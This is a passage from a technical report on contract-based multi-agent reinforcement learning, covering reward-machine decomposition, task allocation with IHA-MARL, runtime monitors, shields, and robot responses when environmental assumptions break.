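- **Grid.** Two agents at opposite ends of a 4 × 3 grid had to swap places without colliding. Moves always worked as intended, so a pair of policies either always succeeded or never did. Training took 10 minutes and found policies that always succeeded, in which each agent went round a different side.
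- **Rooms.** Each of the sixteen rooms had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and be between 21 and 22 at least once. All the rooms are alike, so one policy, trained with three rooms in 10 minutes, served for the whole ring.
- **Traffic.** Nine junctions each had to keep the queue at no more than 20 cars for 100 steps. Training took 100 minutes.

For the rooms and the traffic lights, the plotted curves show success estimated from 1,000 simulated runs at each stage of training. They measure how the policies performed with one another as neighbours, not the lower bound, and for the rooms the two can differ greatly.

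The rooms' task needs no learning. With every heater fixed at 0.4, all the temperatures approach 21.7 degrees. We calculate from the model that if they start anywhere between 17 and 23, they are all between 21 and 22 by step 24. So the best joint probability is 1, without communication.

Suppose one room starts at 20 degrees and its neighbours can behave in any way their own specifications allow. Both neighbours can stay at 17 degrees except for one visit each to 21, at different times. The middle room then never gets above 20.96 degrees, even at full power, and so misses its target. Its worst-case value is therefore 0, which makes the product for the ring 0 as well. The method allows for a coarse model of what the neighbours can physically do, and a model that excludes such behaviour could raise the bound. Without one, the contract is too weak an assumption for this task. A better contract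 would require each room to reach 21 degrees by a certain step and stay there.

### Splitting a team's reward machine

The methods so far start with one contract per component, but often the designer has only a task for the whole team. In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) write the team's task as a single reward machine and split it into one machine per agent.

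Their main example has three agents and coloured barriers. Agent 1 presses a yellow button, which lets agent 2 through to a green button. Pressing it lets agent 3 through. Agents 2 and 3 must then stand on a red button together so that agent 1 can reach the goal. The team machine reads all these events, but each agent has a smaller set of events that concern it. Agent 1's are "yellow pressed", "red pressed" and "goal reached".

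The designer builds an agent's machine by merging any two states connected by an event outside the agent's set, until each remaining event leads from a merged state to only one other. Agent 1's machine then requires it to press yellow, wait for red to be pressed, and go to the goal. In contract terms, agent 1 assumes that red will be pressed and guarantees the other two events.

The split is valid if the agents' machines, run in parallel and moving together on shared events, behave exactly like the team machine. The technical term is "bisimilar", and a program can check it. The team then completes its task exactly when every agent completes its own. If Vᵢ is the probability that agent i completes its part, the team's probability V satisfies

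max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N)

The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one agent fails is at most the sum of their chances of failing. If nine agents each succeed with probability 0.99, the bound is 0.91, the same as the product of their success probabilities to two decimal places. If each succeeds with probability 0.9, the bound is only 0.10, while the product is 0.39.

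Each agent trains alone, so the training program has to simulate its teammates' events. In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025), an awaited event arrives with probability 0.3 at each step, or after 3.3 steps on average. If real teammates take 30 steps and the run has a time limit, an agent's success rate in training is too high to use in the bound. Neary and colleagues also assume that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and action, which rules out robots that can block or push one another.

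Where these assumptions hold, the split greatly reduces the training needed. On a task in which two agents must meet, Neary and colleagues' method learned more than ten times faster than a single learner controlling both. With ten agents, it quickly learned to complete the task, while two methods in which the agents learn independently failed to do so within the training allowed.

Some sensible tasks fail the check. In an example from Corazza and colleagues, agent 1 must close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and agent 2 must go through the door and start a generator. The team fails if agent 2 starts the generator before the pipe is closed. Suppose agent 1 unlocks the door, agent 2 goes through and starts the generator, and agent 1 then closes the pipe. Both agents' reward machines give a reward because each agent has completed its own tasks, but the team has failed. Agent 2 can't avoid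 this, because it has no information about the pipe.

In the example's map, though, a one-way ramp keeps agent 1 from going back to the pipe after it has unlocked the door. Corazza and colleagues write this as a temporal formula, compile it to a DFA and run that DFA alongside both sides of the comparison. The check then ignores event orders that cannot happen, and the split passes with the same bounds as before. This result assumes that the ramp is one-way. If agent 1 could climb back up, both agents might collect their rewards in a flooded building. The formula is a safety property, so a contract machine could report the first run that violates it.

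*Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes how to generate the team machine, which otherwise has to be written by hand, from a coarse model of the environment and a logical formula for the team's goal, and then split it. On the paper's benchmarks, including Neary and colleagues' buttons benchmark, agents learned at least as efficiently with the generated machines as with previously published ones.

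### One small automaton per event

Klukas and Neary split the task further, into single events. Their example is a maze in which a chess king, knight and rook press coloured plates to open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. The knight has to press the yellow plate first, because only it can get there. Later, the rook has to hold the yellow plate while the knight holds the blue one. In Neary and colleagues' method, a machine that includes "yellow pressed" includes both occasions. Klukas and Neary give each occasion its own name so that they can assign the two separately.

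For every named event they build an automaton with three states:

- **armed:** the team may still need the event later;
- **active:** the event can happen now;
- **resolved:** the team can no longer need it.

The automaton reads only its own event and any others that change its state. For the parcel task from the corridor, with the events "collect" and "deliver", the states are:

| Progress of the task | Automaton for "collect" | Automaton for "deliver" |
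|---|---|---|
| Nothing done yet | active | armed |
| Parcel collected | resolved | active |
| Parcel delivered | resolved | resolved |

By the decomposition theorem, these automata, run in parallel, reproduce the team's automaton exactly, so there is no need to search for a split that passes a check. The proof relies mainly on the fact that every unfinished state of the task has an event leading out of it, and that event's automaton is active only in that state. No two states can therefore give the same row in the table.

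The theorem requires a single final state that the team can reach from every other state. The door machine does not qualify, because no path leads from b or f to d. In Klukas and Neary's contracts, failure usually means running out of time.

A contract contains an automaton, a time limit and a required success probability for each event, along with a dispatch rule that gives the probability of each possible next event. An event's entry states are the states in which an agent might have to start, including every state in which the previous event could have left the team. The agent meets the contract for the event if, from every entry state, it brings the event about within the time limit with at least the required probability.

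The team works on one event at a time, and learners not involved in that event idle. Each contract therefore relies only on events that have already happened, so the dependencies cannot be circular. Along a fixed route through the task, the team's probability of success is at least the product of the required probabilities, because each one holds from every entry state.

### Deciding who does what

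The designer may not know in advance which agent is good at which event. Klukas and Neary's training program, IHA-MARL, finds out as it goes:

1. It estimates how often each trained agent succeeds at each event, and counts untrained pairs as 0.
2. An optimiser chooses a route, an agent for each event and a required probability for each, so that the team reaches its target with as little further improvement as possible.
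3. The program trains up to ten of the chosen policies, starting with those furthest below their requirement.
4. It tests them again and returns to step 2. If a policy has used up its training budget, the optimiser has to take its success rate as it is.

In the maze, the optimiser first chose the upper of two routes. After about 0.9 million training steps, the king still succeeded at pressing the first yellow plate only 1% of the time and at reaching the throne 55% of the time, so the optimiser switched to the lower route and assigned two of its plates to the knight. After 2.75 million steps, the estimated success rates for the six events on that route multiplied to about 0.96. These figures come from a single training run, and Klukas and Neary report one completed attempt by the finished team.

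The experiments compared IHA-MARL with three other methods on three benchmarks: a version of the three-button task, a two-agent task with four buttons, and a kitchen in which two cooks make soup. In the first of the other methods, every agent learned the full team task. The second used a fixed split of the task, and the third chose among ten candidate splits. Each benchmark used five training seeds, with 50 final tests per seed. IHA-MARL succeeded in every test, while the other methods were less consistent. Fifty successes in a row support a lower bound of about 94% on the success rate of the policy tested. IHA-MARL's teams sometimes took longer to finish, as expected when agents take turns.

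Separate timing tests, with three seeds, gave these medians:

| Benchmark | IHA-MARL | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Three buttons | 1.1 s | 10.2–10.8 s |
| Four buttons | 1.9 s | 14.1–15.7 s |
| Kitchen | 132 s | 1,369–1,447 s |

The other methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long as IHA-MARL, but this does not show that contracts make learning that much faster. IHA-MARL updated tables, while the others trained neural networks. The tests also stopped at a nominal 100,000 steps, which the programs counted differently, and did not measure the time to reach a given success rate. Klukas and Neary acknowledge these limits.

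They also warn that their success estimates are not certified. The contract concerns the worst entry state, but the program averages the results of 128 episodes from random entry states. Suppose one entry state in 200 is a dead end. The contract's success probability is then 0, but 128 random starts miss the dead end 53% of the time and can then give a perfect score. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in that average, but not the success probability from an untested state. If there are only a few hundred entry states, the designer can test each one separately.

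### Entry states and idle teammates

The contracts make two assumptions about the rest of the team: an agent starts in an entry state, and its teammates do not interfere while it works. Klukas and Neary do not describe checking either assumption while the team is running.

The first assumption usually holds automatically. The entry states include every state in which the previous event has just happened, so when one contract succeeds, the next agent starts in one of its entry states. The assumption can fail if a sensor reports an event that did not occur, in which case the knight may set off for a gate that is still closed.

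The second assumption is riskier. In the simulated maze, an agent can always idle by standing still, and it never blocks another agent because two can share a square. Real robots take up space, so one parked in a narrow aisle blocks it. If a parked robot rolls off its pressure plate, a gate closes in front of a teammate. The working agent would run out of time without observing the cause, and the failure would count against its policy. Klukas and Neary list relaxing this assumption as future work.

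Both conditions fit the contract form used earlier in this report. "The run starts in an entry state" and "no teammate moves while another is working" are safety properties, so a designer could compile them into the automaton for A. If the labels include the teammates' movements, a timeout caused by a teammate would then end in b, with a break signal.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* | Klukas and Neary |
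|---|---|---|
| Who acts | all components at once | one agent or subteam at a time |
| Communication | each neighbour's label at every step | only events that change an automaton's state |
| Worst case | the neighbours' labels and hidden states at every step | the entry state |
| Reuse | one policy for identical components | any agent that meets the same contract, on any route that includes the event |

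The choice of method depends on whether the agents can take turns. Traffic lights can't, so they need the first method, in which each light receives a label from every neighbour at every step. A team that collects, carries and delivers can often work in sequence, which requires few messages and gives a less pessimistic guarantee, but loses time while agents wait.

Both methods let the designer replace one agent without retraining the others. In the first, a component's local value covers every neighbour that the game allows, so that value stays valid when a neighbour gets a new controller with the same specification. In the second, the replacement must meet the old contract from every entry state. IHA-MARL also copies a trained policy to other events of the same kind, such as the second press of the yellow plate. It then retrains and retests the copy, because the entry states may differ.

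A designer who never replaces a controller can skip the local values and certify the finished team as a whole. This takes no more test runs than certifying a single policy, however many components the team has, but replacing one controller means running all the tests again.

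## Using the monitor after training

After training, the designer can stop computing rewards, but the reward machine usually has to keep running because the learned policy takes the machine state u as an input. The corridor robot, for example, needed u to remember whether it had the parcel. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes its automaton states as finite memory updated by the stream of labels.

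The door contract is an exception, because its states u₀ and u₁ only repeat what s already records. The robot could drive without the machine, but then nobody would learn that the door had failed. Running the machine takes one label and one table lookup per step, and it also produces the break signal. From the step when this signal appears, the contract requires nothing more of the robot, so the designer has to decide separately what the robot should do next.

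### Why the policy is no help after a break

Because training runs end at b, the Q-table has no entries for it, and counterfactual experience adds none. A neural network would output some action given b as input, but no training step shaped that output. Resetting the machine to u₀ does not help much either, because the robot learned its values for u₀ with a door that usually worked. It will probably request the door again and drive up to it.

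*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests trained agents in an environment that sometimes violates an assumption that held during training. The agents control a pump in a mine. The pump must run at the step after high water and stay off at the step after methane, and the assumption is that high water and methane never occur together. A run counts as a success if the pump stays off after methane and runs after high water whenever there was no methane.

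| Agent | Success in training | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning with a fixed shield for both rules | 100% | 0% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 100% | 1% |
| PPO with a penalty for violations | 100% | 1% |
| Deep Q-learning with a shield that adapts at the break | 100% | 100% |

The fixed shield normally replaced actions that would break a rule, but it let every action through when its two rules conflicted, leaving the action to a policy that had never encountered the situation. In the last row, the adapted shield replaced the agent's action on 19% of steps, so the agent still depended on the shield to follow the rules.

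### Stopping or handing over

The simplest response to a break is to stop. This requires no extra training, but stopping has to be safe wherever the signal can arrive. The signal comes only after the step that broke the assumption, so a robot that was already driving may have hit the door. A robot that stops in the door's path can also keep a slow door from ever opening. This robot should therefore back away from the door and wait for an operator. The designer can test this response from each position where a break can occur.

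Another response is to hand control to a simpler program. Georgescu and colleagues trace shielding back to this idea, known as the simplex architecture, in which a dependable safety controller supervises an unreliable one. The delivery robot's fallback could be a handwritten program that slowly returns the parcel to the depot without using any doors.

The fallback needs no learning, but it has to work from wherever the learned policy leaves the robot. If the episode ends with r_E = 0 when the assumption breaks, training does not favor positions from which the fallback can succeed, because a break in a tight corner earns the same reward as one in an open hall. The designer can run the fallback in simulation after each break and change the reward to −1 if it fails. A bonus for success would give the robot an incentive to cause the break itself by jamming the door.

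### Switching to a weaker contract

Phan-Minh and Murray (2019), in *Contracts of Reactivity*, argue that a single pair (A, G) is too fragile. In their example, robot valets run a parking garage, and the contract assumes that each valet works at a certain speed. If one car runs out of fuel and delays its valet, the assumption is false, and the contract permits all the other valets to abandon their work. A single guarantee must also hold in the worst conditions the assumption allows, so one unusually slow valet raises the waiting time that the garage can promise to everyone.

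Their reactive contracts contain several assumptions and several guarantees, and specify the orders in which one assumption may replace another and which guarantee applies at each stage. The system must meet the current guarantee as long as the current assumption holds, and must switch to the new guarantee as soon as the assumption changes.

For the robot, a second contract could be

A₂: the door is open at one of the ten steps after each request

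G₂ = (¬hit) until (del ∨ ret)

where "ret" means that the robot returns the parcel to the depot. Any trace that satisfies A also satisfies A₂, and any trace that satisfies G also satisfies G₂, so both parts are weaker than before. After the door's first failure, the robot can wait up to nine more steps for it to open, or take the parcel back.

In Phan-Minh and Murray's definition, each new assumption starts afresh at the switch. That would lose track of the unanswered request, so this designer should run the automaton for A₂ from the beginning and start only G₂ at the break. The machine then has two open states before the break and, because of the ten-step deadline, eleven after it. The Q-table is six and a half times as large with these 13 open states as it would be with two.

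The system must also be able to tell which assumption now applies. Phan-Minh and Murray ensure this by requiring that no label can be the first label of two different assumptions. A and A₂ violate this requirement, because an uneventful step can begin either. This is harmless if the only possible switch is from A to A₂, but it is a problem if the robot may also switch back. A fault light that is on at every step under A₂ and off at every step under A would solve this problem.

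To learn the second contract, the robot has to practise after breaks, which may be rare. If the door fails in 1% of runs, 10,000 runs contain only about 100 breaks. Making the simulated door fail more often would provide more practice, but it would also teach the robot to rely too little on a working door. It is better to start some episodes just after a break and leave the failure rate unchanged in the others. With a Q-table, these episodes do not change which action is best before a break, because the best action depends only on what can happen from that point on. The robot should also earn the reward for returning the parcel when no break has occurred. Otherwise, it again has a reason to jam the door.

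### Repairing the contract during a run

A designer cannot write a second contract for a failure that nobody foresaw. Georgescu and colleagues generate one while the system is running:

1. A checker detects that the environment has violated an assumption, and pauses the agent.
2. A program weakens the assumption until it allows what has just happened.
3. A synthesis tool tests whether the guarantees are still achievable under the weaker assumption.
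4. If they are not, the program weakens the guarantees as well.
5. The tool builds a new shield from the result.

In the mine, this produced the rule that the pump must run after high water only if there is no methane. The repaired contract is always achievable, and neither its assumption nor its guarantee is stronger than before, but it may still depend on the environment. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted the pump to eventually clear high water every time, which is impossible if the methane never goes away, so they had to add the assumption that periods of two steps without methane keep recurring.

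Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, keep the task unchanged and give the robot new skills. In their introductory example, a robot has to drive from an assembly area to a loading area through an aisle. The assumption is that an obstacle in a parallel walkway stays where it is. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, the monitor interrupts the robot's current skill. The program then relaxes the assumption to allow the observed movement, determines that the existing skills can no longer achieve the task, and creates a new skill for driving through the walkway.

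In a demonstration of the method, a real robot carried a cup between tables. In two of the staged violations, relaxing the assumption took 0.4 seconds, and finding new skills took 16 and 10.7 seconds. If the search finds no suitable skill, the program stops and reports to the user. One run with three violations is not enough to show how often the search succeeds.

The relaxed assumption allows only the exact change the monitor observed, with the robot and every object in the same positions. For the door, it would allow a failure only while the robot is in the cell it occupied when the monitor observed the failure. If the robot moved one cell and the door failed again, that would count as a new violation and start another repair.

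Both methods need a model from which a tool can compute a new strategy. A learned policy does not come with such a model, and retraining it usually takes far longer than a few seconds. The designer of a learning robot therefore has to train policies in advance for the likely alternatives, such as delivery through the side hatch.

### Resuming when the door works again

The automaton for A never leaves a×, so the robot cannot return to its original contract unless something resets the machine. Meng and Kress-Gazit describe an earlier method by Wong and colleagues, in which the user adds the assumption that the obstacle will keep leaving the aisle. The robot then waits until the aisle is clear and continues its original plan.

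The delivery robot could wait for the door in the same way and then restart the contract from u₀, keeping the first failure in the log. A single opening is weak evidence of a repair, so the robot might stand clear of the door, make three test requests and resume only if the door opens each time. A healthy door that opens on 99% of requests passes this test 97% of the time, while a faulty door that opens on 30% passes about 3% of the time. But if the robot repeats the test 50 times, the faulty door has about a 75% chance of passing at least once, so the designer needs to limit the number of tests. A healthy door will usually pass on the first attempt, so the limit will rarely keep the robot from resuming after a false alarm.

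Training must also cover the situations in which the policy resumes. If every training run began at the depot, the robot may never have been beside the door with a parcel on board and little time left. Starting some training runs from such situations solves this, and the designer should include them in the certification tests too.

### Paying for compliance or blocking violations

All of these responses begin after something has gone wrong. A monitor can also block an action before the robot violates its guarantee. A reward machine never blocks actions, so with the door machine, the robot has to hit the door to learn that a hit earns nothing.

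Mallozzi worked on both approaches before the recent research on contract-based shields. MoVEMo, published in 2018, derives a reward function from requirements and verifies it. WiseML followed in 2019. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues describe it in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* as surrounding the learner with monitors, one for each rule. In "shaping" mode, when the agent tries to break a rule, that rule's monitor changes only the reward. In "enforcing" mode, the monitor also blocks the action and either executes a safe one or asks the agent for another.

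Each monitor has a context, such as "there is water nearby", and is active only while the context applies. The context resembles an assumption, but the monitor can become active again when the context returns, whereas a broken assumption in the door machine stays broken.

Mallozzi and colleagues tested WiseML on 150 random grids in which an agent had to cross two rooms without stepping into water. They trained the agent ten times on each grid with the monitors and ten times without. The agent received 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for drowning, and the monitored agent also received −0.1 for each attempt to break a rule. The monitored agent never drowned, while the unmonitored agent drowned thousands of times on average, even in the runs where it eventually learned the task. In one plotted example, it kept drowning after its training had converged. On the smallest grids, training converged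 in 96% of runs with the monitors and 78% without them. On the largest grids, these rates were 66% and 2%.

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with safety. Two of the five rules made the monitors switch on the light and open the door for the agent, and both steps were required to reach the goal. The experiments also assumed that the agent's perception was perfect and the rules were correct, and they used the monitors only during training.

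### Shields for robots that depend on one another

Blocking actions is harder when several robots decide at the same time. Suppose two robots are at opposite ends of a narrow passage. Each can enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both entering. The team gets the highest reward if robot 1 enters and robot 2 waits.

A central shield can allow all three safe combinations. But if each robot has its own shield that allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots always have to wait, and the team loses its best safe option. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a promise to restore that option. If robot 2 promises always to wait, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 enter, and the unsafe combination remains impossible.

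Promises can depend on one another in a circle, so the method checks the whole set together:

1. Compile each robot's promise into an automaton, and combine these automata with the states of the environment.
2. Discard every combined state in which a robot has broken its promise.
3. For each remaining state, look for a non-empty list of allowed actions for each robot. Every combination of listed actions must lead to a remaining state, whatever the outcome. Discard the state if no such lists exist.
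4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing more to discard.

The states that survive are the fixed point of this procedure. The procedure certifies the promises if the starting state survives and the promises together imply the team's safety rule. Each robot's shield is then its list of allowed actions in the current state. The proof is by induction, since the run starts in a surviving state and every combination of allowed actions leads to another surviving state. The robots do not have to communicate during a run if each can work out its own list from what it observes.

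One of the test environments, Pressure Plate, closely resembles the delivery task. Two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Separate shields keep the runner out of both doorways, because a teammate could step off a plate and trap it. The contract requires both teammates to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

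The experiments covered six environments and 15 algorithmic variants, including learners with no shield, with penalties for violations, with separate shields and with contract shields. In three environments, the selected safety rule allowed no separate shields. Where separate shields were possible, learners with contract shields earned more reward than those with separate shields, and came close to a shielded learner that controls all the agents centrally. These comparisons come from learning curves with three runs per setting.

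During training, a selection program switched between certified sets of promises and favoured those with the highest recent team reward. The search considered up to 12,001 sets in one environment and certified up to 390 in another. But in every environment, at most two of the retained sets required more than the safety rule, so the experiments are weak evidence about choosing from a large library. The method also cannot reach the best safe policy if no certified set allows it.

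### What a shield has to know

A reward machine needs only the label of each step, but to build a shield, the designer must also know every state that each action could lead to, though not their probabilities. The contract shields use a simplified, finite model of the environment, which must preserve these possible outcomes and the truth of every proposition in the rules. For a robot with cameras in a busy warehouse, building such a model may be harder than training the policy.

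In return, the shield gives a guarantee that holds from the first training step:

| | Reward machine | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge | the label of each step | the labels and all possible outcomes of each action |
| Violations during training | can happen in any run | none, if the model and the assumptions are correct |
| Violations after training | as rare as the learned policy makes them | none, under the same conditions |
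| Duties such as "eventually deliver" | the learner earns a reward for them | at best, the shield keeps them achievable |

The last row means that a robot with only a shield may stay safe by doing nothing. A designer can combine a shield that prevents hits with a reward machine that encourages deliveries.

A shield built from the door contract would still depend on the assumption A. It would let the robot drive forward at the step after a request, because under A the door will be open by then. If the door fails at that step, the robot hits it despite the shield. A shield that makes no assumption about the door would have to hold the robot back until it detected that the way was clear, which would slow every delivery. The contract shields for teams have the same weakness. If a motor fault pushes a robot off its plate, the team may enter a state that the certification didn't cover, and the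 shields have no list of allowed actions for that state. The robots then need a break signal and a planned response, just as they would without a shield.
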